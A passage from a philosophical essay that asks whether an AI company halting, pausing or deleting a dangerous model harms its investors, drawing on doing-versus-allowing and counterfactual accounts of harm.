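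Bronner replies that people use "cause" in two senses. In the broad sense, an act causes a death if the person would not have died without it, and the doctor at the respirator plainly does that. In the narrow sense, someone causes a death only by doing harm as opposed to allowing it. Bronner's example is a doctor who writes a do-not-resuscitate order for a patient. She may cause his death in the broad sense, because her colleagues would otherwise have revived him, but nobody accuses her of killing him. A board that votes to end a project is in a similar position, because all it does to the investors is tell other people to stop helping them.

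In another of Bronner's examples, a doctor stops a gunshot victim's bleeding with her fingers until he demands that she not touch him. She takes her fingers away, and he dies. Again, she has not killed him, but this may be partly because he refused her help, whereas Ben has not asked the company to stop. The drowning man and the Dutch boy's neighbours are better evidence for McMahan, since none of them agreed to go without help. Bronner shows that the doctor can make the difference without doing the harm, but he does not show exactly what doing the harm would require. As the *Encyclopedia* notes, it is still unclear how to define the narrow sense of causing.

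Persson and Savulescu's more serious objection is to McMahan's reliance on property. He wants to distinguish killing from letting die without first deciding what is permissible, but his distinction depends on which resources properly belong to the provider. They suspect that this just means the resources the provider may rightfully take away. They also argue that, on McMahan's view, a man who scoops fish he has bred out of his own aquarium merely lets them die. If a fish from the sea had slipped in among them, he would apparently kill that one and let the others die, even though he scooped them all out together. McMahan acknowledges this consequence in part.

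The unfed baby offers McMahan a partial defence. The food belongs to the parents, so they let the baby die if they withhold it, but they certainly may not withhold it. Someone can therefore own the help he withdraws and still have no right to withdraw it, so McMahan isn't simply labelling permissible conduct "letting die". He does still need to know who owns what. If a company halts a project, we can't argue that it merely allows its investors' loss and then use that verdict to prove that the project was not partly theirs, because we would have reached the verdict by assuming that the project belonged to the company alone.

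Persson and Savulescu also object that McMahan's provider lets something happen whatever he does. If he leaves the respirator on, he lets the patient live, and if he turns it off, he lets the patient die. They think someone can let a thing happen only if he could instead make the opposite happen. The Dutch boy seems to avoid this objection, because while he stays he is keeping the town dry, not just letting it stay dry. Likewise, staff who work on a project for another three months do more than let its value survive. The objection is harder to answer for a run that they would only have left alone.

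Sometimes withdrawing help creates a new danger. In a case that Persson and Savulescu call Shock, a patient's body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that ending the supply will make him die of shock rather than of his disease. They say that whoever ends the supply kills him. Frances Kamm, whose account is close to McMahan's, accepts that this is killing but gives it almost the same moral weight as letting die. Abruptly halting an AI project could create a new danger in a similar way. If the halt allowed lenders to demand immediate repayment of loans that the company had used for its other projects, shareholders might lose businesses that had been doing well without the halted project. That loss would be hard to describe as merely the end of some help.

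### Preventing someone else from helping

Bronner raises a difficulty of his own about the hospital case. When a doctor withdraws a treatment that other staff began, monitored and adjusted, she prevents them from giving it, just as the intruder does. So it seems that either both kill the patient or neither does, depending on whether preventing others from saving him is killing. McMahan's point about roles may distinguish her from the intruder, since she and her colleagues all act for the hospital. The same point would cover directors who stop the work of their own staff. It wouldn't cover an outsider, such as a regulator who forces a company to halt, because the regulator was never helping the investors.

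Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, adds a third category to killing and letting die. He argues that preventing a person from being saved is a way of doing harm and infringes a negative right, as killing does, but is morally on a par with letting die. If he is right, the greater strictness of negative rights can't explain why killing is worse than letting die. This threatens both Foot's explanation and the simple argument for halting, because some ways of doing harm might need no stronger reason than allowing harm does.

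The case of the intruder makes Hanser's view hard to accept without some limit. The intruder appears to prevent the hospital from saving the patient, and most of us think he does something much worse than a stranger who fails to help. His wish for the patient to die explains part of that judgement, but perhaps not all of it. Hanser's category is easier to accept when someone blocks help for a good reason and means no harm to the person who needs it.

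An online essay, *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, mentions someone who weighs in on a grant application that would have succeeded without her. If she persuades the funders to refuse it, she stops others from giving money rather than withholding her own. A company's board would be in her position if a rival offered to buy and complete an unfinished project, and the board locked the work away to prevent this. The board would be blocking the rival's help as well as ending its own, and on Hanser's view it would be doing harm. But a reason that justifies abandoning the project might also justify refusing the sale. For example, if the project was too dangerous for the company to finish, it was probably too dangerous for the rival to finish.

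### Work that investors have paid for

When a company stops an ordinary project, it withdraws help that its own staff were providing. An unfinished model brings in no money and won't be finished without more work. On McMahan's criteria the company therefore allows the loss, whether it never starts the next training run or stops one partway through. A finished model that the company withholds is more like the cheque in the post, because it could help investors but hasn't begun to. A model already in use does help them, but only as long as the company supplies computers, electricity and maintenance.

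An obvious difficulty with treating investors like patients is that investors paid for the staff and the machines. The drowning man did not pay the swimmer, and the townspeople did not pay the boy. It therefore seems odd to say that the company is withdrawing *its* help from investors.

Lange mentions a case of Julie Tannenbaum's in which someone is freezing to death and a second person gives her a winter coat that belongs to a third. The owner takes the coat back because she would otherwise freeze too. If we considered only who provided the coat, the owner would seem to kill the person wearing it, since she did not give it away. Tannenbaum thinks the owner lets that person die, because the coat was the owner's. It matters who had the right to provide the help, as well as who handed it over.

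Suppose instead that a patient buys his own respirator and hires a technician to run it. If the technician goes home early, she lets him die. Her conduct is much worse because he paid her and she broke an agreement his life depended on, but she still let him die by stopping work that he needed. If she takes the respirator with her, she kills him, because she removes something he supplied.

When a company's staff withhold only their own work, they are like the technician who goes home. It is less clear whether the comparison holds for the company's computers. The patient still owns his respirator, whereas a buyer of new shares gives the company money outright in exchange for them, so computers bought with that money seem to be the company's own property. But this depends on what the shareholder kept in the exchange, which we can't determine from McMahan's criteria.

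Some investors have not supplied the company with anything directly. If Ben bought his share on a stock exchange, his $300 went to the previous owner, so he can't say that the company took his money and gave up. But he did buy the position of someone whose money may once have reached the company, and he could still claim to stand in that person's place.

### The salvage crew

Suppose backers pay a salvage crew $1 million in advance to raise a cargo of copper from a wreck. The crew expect to sell it for $3 million, of which the backers will get $2 million. The crew own their ship and will own any copper they raise, and they can keep the advance even if they fail. Then the crew learn that old artillery shells are mixed in with the copper and might explode in a crowded harbour.

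**(a) The crew turn back before they reach the wreck.** The copper stays where it was, as it would have without them. The crew have stopped helping the backers before finishing the job, so they allow the backers' loss, as a company does when it doesn't start the next training run. The same would be true if they turned back after lowering the first cables, which would be like a company stopping a run partway.

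The backers are also $1 million poorer than before they met the crew, but they handed that money over themselves, and the agreement lets the crew keep it. If the crew knew about the shells when they took the money, taking it harmed the backers, just as knocking a man into the water kills him if nobody pulls him out. If the agreement required the crew to return unspent money, keeping it would be a separate wrong that turning back would not excuse.

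**(b) The crew raise the copper but leave it unsold.** They leave it on a barge moored far from the harbour. It will stay raised without any more effort from them, so this part of their help is complete. But the backers were hoping for money, and they won't get any until the crew find a buyer and deliver the cargo. The crew still only allow the loss, as does a company that withholds a finished model.

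The verdict would be different if the backers had been entitled to collect the copper and sell it themselves, and the crew had chained up the barge to stop them. The crew would then be preventing the backers from getting their money another way. Shareholders in an AI company don't usually have another way, because they can't release its model themselves.

**(c) The crew throw the copper overboard.** The copper would have stayed on deck without any further effort, so the crew are undoing finished work, like the worker who removes his seal. The verdict therefore changes from allowing to doing, at least for the loss of the copper. Deleting a model matches this case.

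The backers may be hardly worse off than if the crew had left the copper on the barge. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone would make the cargo safe and the crew would sell it after all. That chance was worth $200,000 to the backers, and the crew destroy it by throwing the copper away. The crew had already allowed the backers to go without the other $1.8 million when they decided not to sell. So deleting a model that a company would never have released may do very little harm to its investors.

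The copper belongs to the crew, which complicates the case further. McMahan's remarks about self-sustaining help suggest that the crew do harm when they throw it overboard, but his remarks about resources suggest that they only allow harm, because the backers were depending on the crew's property. I don't expect the pipe sealer case to settle this, since ownership of the seal plays no part in it. The crew have destroyed the copper, but whether they have done harm to the backers depends on whether the backers had any claim to it before it was sold.

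**(d) The crew throw overboard goods that the backers already owned.** Suppose the backers had lent the crew some pumps, and the crew throw them into the sea to lighten the ship and get the shells away from the harbour. The backers owned the pumps before the voyage began and never needed the crew's help to have them. The crew do harm as clearly as the man who takes away the net. The backers can prove their loss by pointing to the missing pumps, without mentioning what they hoped to make from the copper. The crew may still be justified if throwing away the pumps was the only way to protect the people in the harbour.

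Few halts resemble this, but scrapping an investor's equipment would. This could happen if a cloud provider both owned shares in an AI company and rented machines to it. If the company only switched the machines off, the provider would still have them. If the company destroyed them so that nobody could recover a dangerous model, it would harm the provider as their owner, whatever happened to the provider's shares.

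## Whether a lost gain is a harm

So far we have assumed that Ben's loss harms him, and asked only whether the company does the harm or allows it. But if he has merely missed a gain, the company neither does nor allows harm, and he is like the neighbour whom nobody offered the spare concert ticket. Whether Ben is harmed depends partly on what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The golf clubs

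Most of the disagreement concerns the counterfactual comparative account, which Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) discuss in *Doing Harm*. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. A burglar harms a householder, for example, because she would still have her jewellery if he had stayed away. To apply the account, we compare how well her life actually goes with how well it goes in the closest possible world without the event, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours. If her life goes better in that world, the event harms her, and the size of the harm is the difference.

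Ben Bradley objects to the view that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In his example, which Hanna (2015) quotes in *Harm*, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the view implies that Batman harms him. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin. If Bradley is right, showing that investors would have been richer without a halt isn't enough to prove that the halt harms them.

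On this account, not every missing benefit is a harm. In a case that Carlson and colleagues take from Justin Klocksiem, Clark has a $50 note in his pocket, wonders for no particular reason whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides against it. If Clark hadn't decided against it, he might have remained undecided or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would still not have the money. So the decision need not harm Jimmy. If "Jimmy's not receiving $50" were an event, it would harm him, but then not receiving $1,000 would also harm someone who had just received $50. The account is plausible only if we don't count such things as events.

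Similarly, a board that briefly considers a new model and drops the idea probably doesn't harm its shareholders, since the idea might have come to nothing anyway. The account implies harm more clearly when a halt interrupts a settled plan. In another of Klocksiem's cases, which Hanna discusses, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem thinks Archie was probably never going to part with the hat, so his change of mind makes no difference to Jughead. Hanna replies that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If he kept the hat because a fashion critic's mockery made him worry that Jughead wouldn't like it, he might well have handed it over had he ignored the critic.

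The same question arises when a company always planned to release a model only if it passed certain safety tests, and the model fails them. The staff might have withheld the model even if the board had never voted to do so. If so, the vote costs Ben nothing on the counterfactual account, although the failed tests may have cost him a great deal.

### Does Batman's decision harm Robin?

Hanna thinks Batman's change of mind harms Robin. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs, and does this only by changing Batman's mind. So if Batman's change of mind doesn't harm Robin, the Joker doesn't harm him either. Similarly, if a safety researcher harms Ben by persuading the board to halt, the board's change of mind must harm him too, because that is how she affects him.

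Someone who doubts that Batman harms Robin could reverse this argument and conclude that the Joker doesn't harm him either. Hanna expects this reply, but thinks it is much harder to defend when the benefit is larger. A thief who steals the medicine that a messenger is taking to a dying woman surely harms her, even though she never had it. Hanna adds that a harm can be large without giving anybody a strong reason to avoid it. If Batman decides not to give Robin a fortune, the harm is much greater than with the golf clubs, but Batman is still entitled to keep his money.

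Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, also accepts that Robin suffers a harm, which he calls preventive harm. He thinks we can explain away the feeling that nothing harmful has happened, and that his account is compatible with various views about how much harm matters morally. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. But even if Feit is right, his conclusion is of little use to a critic of halting. The simple argument for halting depends on the premise that harming people is harder to justify than failing to benefit them. If some failures to benefit are harms, we can't conclude that the company needs an especially strong reason for a halt just because it harms Ben.

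In *Harming as making worse off*, Duncan Purves tries to avoid the conclusion that Batman harms Robin. He keeps the counterfactual comparison but adds that an event harms a person only if it makes him as well or badly off as he is, and doesn't merely allow him to be so. Batman only allows Robin to go on without new clubs. On this account, whether a halt harms Ben would depend partly on whether the company does something to him or lets something happen.

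In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe a case that is a problem for both Purves's account and the original one. Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and the other even better. He gives Robin the very good set, but if he hadn't, he would have given him the better one. Batman's gift makes Robin as well off as he is, and Robin would have been better off without it, so Purves's account implies that the gift harms him. If Batman had kept both sets, he would merely have allowed Robin to go without, and so would not have harmed him. By the same reasoning, a company that released a restricted version of a model instead of the full version could harm its investors, while a company that released nothing would not. That can't be right if the restricted version makes investors a good deal of money.

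Klocksiem's solution, in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), is to distinguish the existence of a harm from responsibility for it. He holds that Robin suffers a harm, but that Batman does not do it. On his view, an agent does harm only if he is causally or morally responsible for it, and Batman is neither, because his role is passive and he has no duty to give the clubs away. Carlson and colleagues reply that if Batman makes a decision that is a harm to Robin, then Batman harms Robin, just as somebody who performs a kick kicks.

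This reply is also a problem for the view that a company merely allows a harm to Ben when it halts the project. If the board's decision is a harm to him, the board seems to do that harm by making the decision. We can avoid this conclusion by using "harm" for Ben's loss instead of the decision that led to it. Johansson and Risberg use the noun for events, but they acknowledge that many philosophers use it for the bad state a person ends up in. In that sense, a board can allow a harm by making a decision.

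On Johansson and Risberg's own account, an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. They don't define "adversely affects", and they suggest that we suspend judgement about whether Batman's decision about the golf clubs harms Robin. The decision prevents Robin's life from getting better, but it also leaves him as well off as he would have been if Batman had done nothing. They think it is a strength of their account that it leaves unclear cases unclear, but this also means that it can't settle a dispute between Ben and the company. Ben's case may be clearer than Robin's, though, because something that Ben already owned has fallen in value.

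### A fund, a pension saver and an employee

The same fall in the share price can affect people's lives very differently. Suppose three other shareholders own shares when the company abandons its project and the price falls from $300 to $40, a drop of about 87%. A fund that belongs to a few very rich families loses the most money. A woman with 1% of her pension in the company loses a little under 0.9% of her pension. An employee with all his savings in company shares loses about 87% of his savings.

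On the counterfactual account, harm depends on how well people's lives go, so the number of dollars lost doesn't settle whether someone was harmed. If the rich families go on living exactly as they would have, the halt may not harm them at all. The pension saver will be slightly worse off in retirement. Hanna says that anyone reluctant to call such a small difference a harm could revise the account so that an event counts as a harm only if it makes someone's life worse by at least a certain amount. The employee suffers a serious harm with or without that revision, because he may have to work for years longer or give up a house he was about to buy.

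The best-known version of the counterfactual theory is Joel Feinberg's. Purshouse, who defends it, explains that an event harms a person if it leaves her interests worse off than they would otherwise have been. For Feinberg, people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out, so all three investors have an interest in the company. Abandoning the project sets back the fund's interest even if nobody who owns the fund has to live differently. But when Feinberg discussed what the law may forbid, he also used a narrower sense of "harm", in which the setback must also wrong the person. Whether the halt harms the investors in that sense depends on what the company owed them.

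Seana Shiffrin rejects the comparison altogether. On her view, harm is a bad condition, such as pain or injury, and a person can be in one whatever would have happened otherwise. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, calls such theories non-comparative and develops an account that combines them with comparative ones. Shiffrin's view is appealing partly because it might explain why we seem to have stronger reasons not to harm people than to benefit them. According to Hanna, Shiffrin complains that the counterfactual account doesn't capture this difference.

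If Shiffrin is right, the rich families are not harmed, and neither is the pension saver unless she was already close to poverty. The employee is harmed if he can't pay his rent or afford medical treatment. But if he has a good salary and can rebuild his savings, he may not be harmed, even though he lost nearly all of them. This is hard to accept, because we would usually say that a thief who stole the same amount had harmed him, however comfortable he remained. Johansson and Risberg raise a similar objection to the view that an event harms someone only by causing a state that is bad in itself. A painless killing may cause no such state, but it surely harms the victim.

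Matthew Hanser's account deals better with the thief, because it treats harm as the loss of a good that someone has. In one of his examples, an injury reduces a Nobel Prize winner's mental abilities from exceptional to merely very good. She is still cleverer than most people, so her condition isn't bad, but she has lost something. Applied to money, this suggests that abandoning the project harms all three investors, including the rich families, if the market value of a share is a good the investor has. If they have only the shares themselves, the halt takes nothing from them, since they own as many shares as before.

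### Five baselines for Ada and Ben

We need a baseline to say how much better or worse off a halt leaves Ada and Ben. The table compares the value of one share after the halt with five baselines. "Yesterday's price" is the $300 that a share was worth before the company decided.

| Baseline | Ada, after a pause | Ada, after abandonment | Ben, after a pause | Ben, after abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
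| Purchase price (Ada $100, Ben $300) | +$140 | −$60 | −$60 | −$260 |
| Yesterday's price ($300) | −$60 | −$260 | −$60 | −$260 |
| The project had succeeded ($500) | −$260 | −$460 | −$260 | −$460 |
| The project had failed ($0) | +$240 | +$40 | +$240 | +$40 |
| What the company owes (a share of what remains) | No shortfall | No shortfall | No shortfall | No shortfall |

Abandoning the project leaves Ben $460 worse off, $40 better off or with exactly what the company owes him, depending on the row. The decision and the $40 share he ends up with are the same in every row. Two people could therefore agree about everything the company did and what Ben's share is now worth, but disagree about whether he was harmed.

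The purchase price is a poor baseline for measuring what the halt did. Measured from that price, Ada's gain includes the rise from $100 to $300 before the company made its decision. After a pause she is still $140 up, but she was $200 up the day before, so the pause cost her $60, the same amount it cost Ben. He may be more upset than Ada because he has lost part of what he paid, but the company can't say that it harmed him and helped her by doing the same thing to two identical shares. How people actually react to such differences is a question for experiments.

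Using yesterday's price as the baseline avoids this problem, because this compares each investor's position just before the halt with their position just after. *What it means for an event to harm* is a recent defence of this kind of historical baseline. Johansson and Risberg use the case of Bamm-Bamm to object to before-and-after comparisons. Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before he took the drug, but his mother has plainly harmed him by preventing his recovery.

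The objection is less troubling for shares, because their price already includes the improvement that buyers expect. Suppose a share was worth $300 yesterday because it had a 60% chance of being worth $500. When that chance disappears, Ben misses a gain he might have made, but he also loses value on a share he could have sold for $300. This is one reason it is hard to say whether a halt takes something from investors or only fails to give them something.

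Suppose Robin hears about the golf clubs, and a friend offers him $50 for whatever Batman is going to give him. Robin refuses, and then Batman keeps the clubs. Robin now has nothing to sell, though that morning his hope of a gift was worth $50 to someone else. It would be strange if the friend's offer turned Batman's failure to benefit Robin into a harm, because Batman did the same thing in Bradley's version. So the fall in Ben's share price doesn't by itself prove that the halt harmed him. We also need to know whether he had a claim on what the company might do, or only a hope that other people would pay for.

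Using yesterday's share price as the baseline for harm has another odd consequence. Suppose two companies' shares are each worth $40. One company starts a promising project, its shares rise to $300, and they fall back to $40 when it abandons the project. The other never starts one. People who held shares in either company throughout end up with the same amount, but on this baseline the first company's decision to stop cost its shareholders $260. A company could avoid ever causing such a loss by never starting a promising project, but this wouldn't make its shareholders any richer.

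The counterfactual account asks what would have happened if the company had gone on, so it seems to need either the row for success or the row for failure. But perhaps there is no fact about which is right. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are a matter of chance, the standard way of understanding "would have" makes the value of any event for a person extremely indeterminate, from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the account can avoid this only by using theories that let us ignore untypical outcomes. Such theories wouldn't help much with Ben, since failure had a 40% chance and so would be a fairly typical outcome.

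Adam Wingårdh raises a related objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He says earlier critics objected to how these accounts handle certain special cases, but he thinks the accounts fail in most ordinary cases too. He argues that there is usually no fact about whether the victim would have been better off if the harm had never happened. If Wingårdh is right, the problem with Ben's case isn't limited to risky investments.

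We can still weight the two outcomes by their chances. If the company abandons the project, Ben is $460 worse off than if it had succeeded (a 60% chance) and $40 better off than if it had failed (a 40% chance). The average is 0.6 × (−$460) + 0.4 × $40 = −$260. For a pause, it is 0.6 × (−$260) + 0.4 × $240 = −$60. These averages equal his losses measured against yesterday's price, because that price was the average value of continuing. But the average describes the prospect Ben lost, not how his life would have gone. If the company had continued, he would have ended up with $500 or nothing, never $300.

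The last row compares what Ben has with what he should have. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes Joseph Raz's view that we can harm someone by denying him what is due to him. Raz says that an act or omission harms a person if he is "worse off after them than he should then be", even if he is no worse off than he was before. A shareholder has a residual claim, and if that is all the company owes Ben, he isn't short of anything when his share of what remains is worth $40. A lender who was owed $100 and paid $40 would be $60 short, whatever his loan would have sold for the day before. This baseline depends on the assumption that the company owes shareholders nothing more than a share of what remains, which still needs a defence.

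Daniel Immerman has proposed a sixth baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If a company's staff did nothing, they would not produce a model, so by this baseline a decision not to start a training run leaves Ben no worse off. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once, as a company with thousands of staff always does.

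Alastair Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from the variety of baselines. He thinks the basic facts are all comparisons with particular alternatives, and there is no further basic fact about whether an act harms someone, so it is a mistake to ask which row of the table gives the real harm. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the opposite view, arguing partly that people who want to avoid harming others, and courts that deal with injuries, need a definite answer. A court may need one, but it can choose a baseline that suits its purposes without showing that it is right for every moral question.

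*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes a different way to choose the comparison. On this account, a situation raises questions about what is good for a person, and only some alternatives are directly relevant to each question. If Ben wonders whether he should have sold yesterday, he needs yesterday's price, while Ada needs her purchase price to decide whether she was right to invest at all. But the company is asking how its own decision affects them both, and neither comparison corresponds to an option it had.

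### Money that has already gone

When a company abandons a project, it may announce a write-off, which lowers the value of an asset on its books because it no longer expects to recover that value. The write-off doesn't measure what the halt cost investors, because the company spent the money earlier and would still have spent it if the project had gone on. Money that is gone either way is called a sunk cost, and it doesn't affect the comparison between stopping and continuing.

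Suppose a company has spent $800 million training a model, recorded the spending as an asset, and needs another $200 million to finish. It expects the finished model to bring in $700 million. If it abandons the model, it writes off $800 million but keeps the $200 million it was about to spend. Compared with finishing the model, abandoning it costs shareholders $700 million − $200 million = $500 million. If the company expected the model to bring in only $150 million, abandoning it would leave them $50 million better off, and the write-off would still be $800 million.

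Johansson and Risberg have an example that helps explain the mistake. An economist believes the economy is in bad shape, and she is so reliable that if she hadn't believed it, the economy would have been in good shape. Her belief is a sign of the trouble and doesn't cause it. A careful accountant's write-off is similar. If he hadn't made it, that might have been because the asset had kept its value. Delaying the write-off would not protect investors from the loss, but it might mislead people who bought shares in the meantime.

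A write-off can itself cause an additional loss. If a loan agreement allowed the lender to demand early repayment once the company's recorded assets fell below a certain level, the write-off might force the company to sell something at a bad price. Halting the project can also reduce the value of equipment that is useful only for that project, but then the halt causes the loss and the write-off only records it. We can't work out the size of either loss from the amount investors originally put in.

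The same point applies to what Ada and Ben paid. Ada can't get back her $100, or Ben his $300, by persuading the company to go on. The company's decision can only affect what their shares are worth from now on. So when the company abandons the project, each of them loses $260 measured from yesterday's price, even though Ben invested three times as much.

### Projects that would have stopped anyway

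If a regulator would have closed the project on the same day the company abandoned it, Ben's share would have been worth $40 either way, so the counterfactual account implies that the company's decision does not harm him. If the regulator would have closed the project six months later, the harm is only whatever Ben would have gained in those six months. The same reasoning applies if a fire would have destroyed the company's computers.

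Bradley thinks this sort of result counts against the account. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems to harm Batman, even though he would have died anyway. Johansson and Risberg similarly point out that a stock market crash can damage an economy even if another event would otherwise have done as much damage.

Hanna replies by distinguishing harm in some respect from harm overall. A life-saving operation harms a patient in one respect because it cuts her open, but benefits her overall. He thinks the heart attack harms Batman in some respect, partly because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of the rest of his life. Hanna borrows the idea of such a group from Feit. But the heart attack doesn't harm Batman overall unless it is more painful than the cannonball would have been. On this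 view, the company's decision and the regulator's readiness to act together cost Ben $260, although he would have lost the same amount if only one of them had been present.

This seems reasonable to say about Ben, who has no reason to care which of them ends the project if the result is the same. But it doesn't show that the company had nothing to do with his loss. In Howard-Snyder's example, the assassin Sassan kills his victim even though a second assassin was ready to shoot. So a company may be able to point to the regulator to show that investors would have lost the money anyway, but that doesn't prove the company only allowed the loss.

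More often, a company will know only that a regulator might have stepped in. Suppose there was an even chance that a regulator would close the project if the company went on, and buyers didn't know this when they paid $300 a share. Ben would then have had an even chance of ending up with a share worth $40 or with the gamble worth $300, so going on was worth $170 to him. Abandoning the project therefore cost him $130, although his share price fell by $260. The other $130 was a mistake in the price, which he would have lost as soon as buyers learned about the regulator.

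The problem is harder when the company itself would otherwise have done something worse. Hanna discusses Norcross's case of Bobby Knight, who gets angry with a philosopher and chokes him. If Knight hadn't applied what he had been learning about controlling his temper, he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. The counterfactual account implies that the choking benefits the philosopher overall, which is absurd if Knight could have left him alone.

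Suppose, likewise, that a board pauses its project and would otherwise have abandoned it. Ben's share is worth $240 instead of $40, so the account implies that the pause benefits him by $200. For free actions, Hanna's solution compares what the agent did with what would have happened if he had not acted in that way at all. The agent's more basic intentions determine what counts as the same way. If pausing and abandoning were two ways for the board to carry out its intention to halt the project, we should compare the pause with continuing the project. The pause then costs Ben $60, measured by the average value of continuing. Hanna's solution assumes that the board was free to continue, and he acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether acting freely requires the ability to do otherwise.

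## Expected returns: what investors own and what they hope for

We have to separate what belongs to Ben from what he only hoped for to tell whether abandoning the project denies him anything the company owed him. What belongs to him also affects whether the company does harm or only allows it, because the main defence of that distinction starts from the idea that people have authority over what is theirs.

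### Authority over what is yours

Quinn returns to the man trapped on the road ahead of the rescuers. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, the rescuers could drive over him whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. His wishes about his own body would carry no extra weight. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn says such a body "seems rather to belong to the human community". Something is a person's own only if his say over it can outweigh the greater needs of others. Quinn concludes that rights against interference come before rights to help.

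He also argues that rights to help can't come first. If they did, we would be allowed to kill two people to save one. But the two would then be in danger, and their combined right to help would outweigh the one person's. Woollard notes in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have criticised this argument.

Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn shows only that people need some protected rights. She thinks his reasoning would equally support giving priority to rights over just the upper half of the body, though that would be arbitrary.

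In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to explain why people need this protection. She imagines Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital at once. A boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped. If he pushes it, he damages Victor's body, which belongs to Victor. In another version, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would miss his treatment. If morality required him to do this, Victor's need would take over Bob's car and body. Woollard calls both intrusions "imposition" and argues that nothing would really be ours without protection against both. That protection comes from the rule against doing harm, which forbids Bob to push the boulder onto Victor, together with the permission to allow harm, which lets him go for treatment instead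 of saving Victor.

This protection has limits. Woollard accepts that Bob might have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if the drive seriously damaged his car. The car would stop belonging to him only if he had to give it up whenever somebody else had more use for it.

The argument is most convincing for people's bodies, which a dangerous AI model might injure. Woollard says that our authority over our bodies matters much more than our authority over other things and is harder to override. Some possessions also matter more than others. The legal theorist Margaret Jane Radin thinks we respect a spouse's attachment to her wedding ring in a way we don't respect a fetishist's attachment to a shoe. Ben's share is less personal than either, since he would be just as happy with another share of the same value, or with the cash. So even if the company took something from Ben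 by stopping, he would have weaker protection against that than other people have against injury.

### Bob's car and Victor's car

Woollard uses belonging to classify the cases of withdrawn help that troubled McMahan. Suppose a parked car stands between Victor and the rolling boulder, and Bob drives the car away to get to hospital. Bob allows Victor's death if the car is his own, but does the harm if the car is Victor's, even though his movements and the way Victor dies are the same in both cases.

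In another of Woollard's cases, a woman's bank account automatically sends its interest to a poor village every month, and the villagers have bought food with it for over a year. If she takes her money out, she still only allows them to go hungry, because the money is hers. Woollard concludes that what matters is whether the help uses something that belongs to the person who withdraws it. Whether the help has begun or would continue unattended doesn't matter in itself.

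Like McMahan's point about resources, Woollard's test implies that a company allows its investors' loss when it stops an unattended run on its own computers. The test also implies that the company only allows the loss when it deletes a finished model that belonged to it alone, a case that McMahan's criteria did not clearly settle. Bennett's and Quinn's accounts both imply the opposite about deletion.

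Belonging in Woollard's sense requires less than legal ownership. A car Bob has rented counts as his during the rental, though he can't sell it. Blair (2015) reports in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* that, in Woollard's later book, a barrier also counts as the victim's if he has a claim to it that isn't based on need. A lender who had taken a company's machines as security for a loan would have such a claim. If the company scrapped the machines, it might do harm to the lender even though it still legally owned them.

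Blair also describes Woollard's account of the actor who doesn't turn up. A failure to act is normally only a background condition, but it can become part of what causes a harm if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. Audiences take it for granted that actors will appear, so the absent actor does harm. The same argument might seem available to investors in a company that had released a new model every spring for ten years, who could say that withholding the next one does harm.

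Blair objects that this part of the account makes the difference between doing harm and allowing it depend on how common an act is. If a woman removes the brake cable from her car because of local thieves, and a thief steals the car and crashes, she surely does harm. But if people in her neighbourhood often removed brake cables, a missing cable would surprise nobody, so it seems that she would merely allow the harm. Likewise, the first company to withhold a finished model might harm its investors, while the twentieth would only allow them to be harmed. It is hard to believe that Ben's complaint could depend on how many other companies had done the same. If his expectations matter, it must be because he had some right to rely on them.

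### What a shareholder owns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* describes property as a general term for the rules that govern people's access to and control of things. Different rules cover a share, the company that issued it and the money the company may earn, so the question of whether Ben's "investment" belongs to him is too vague.

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated several relations that lawyers had all been calling rights. A person has a claim if someone else has a duty to him. He has a liberty to do something if he has no duty to refrain from it, but his liberty alone doesn't give anyone else a duty. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't agree to stay out of his way. The man wrongs nobody by eating the salad, but an owner who keeps hold of the dish doesn't wrong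 him either.

| | What Ben has | What would violate his right |
|---|---|---|
| The share | A claim that nobody takes or cancels it, and a power to sell it | Someone transfers it out of his account |
| The company's computers and models | No claim to them, and no liberty to use them | Nothing, as he has no right over them |
| The residual claim | A claim to his part of whatever the company pays out, or has left after its debts | The directors pay the other shareholders and leave him out |
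| Future profit | A liberty to enjoy his part if it comes, but no claim that anyone earn it | Nothing, unless someone has promised it |

The price of Ben's share is what other people will pay for the rights in the table, not something else he owns. It can fall without anyone violating those rights. When a rival company releases a better model, Ben's share loses value, but the rival has taken nothing from him.

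However, a company can take value from a shareholder without taking any of his shares. Suppose the company has 100 shares worth $300 each, or $30,000 in total. The directors issue another 100 shares to their friends for nothing. The company is worth as much as before, but Ben now owns one share in 200, worth $150. The directors have moved the other $150 to their friends. If they abandon the project instead, Ben loses more, but nobody receives what he loses.

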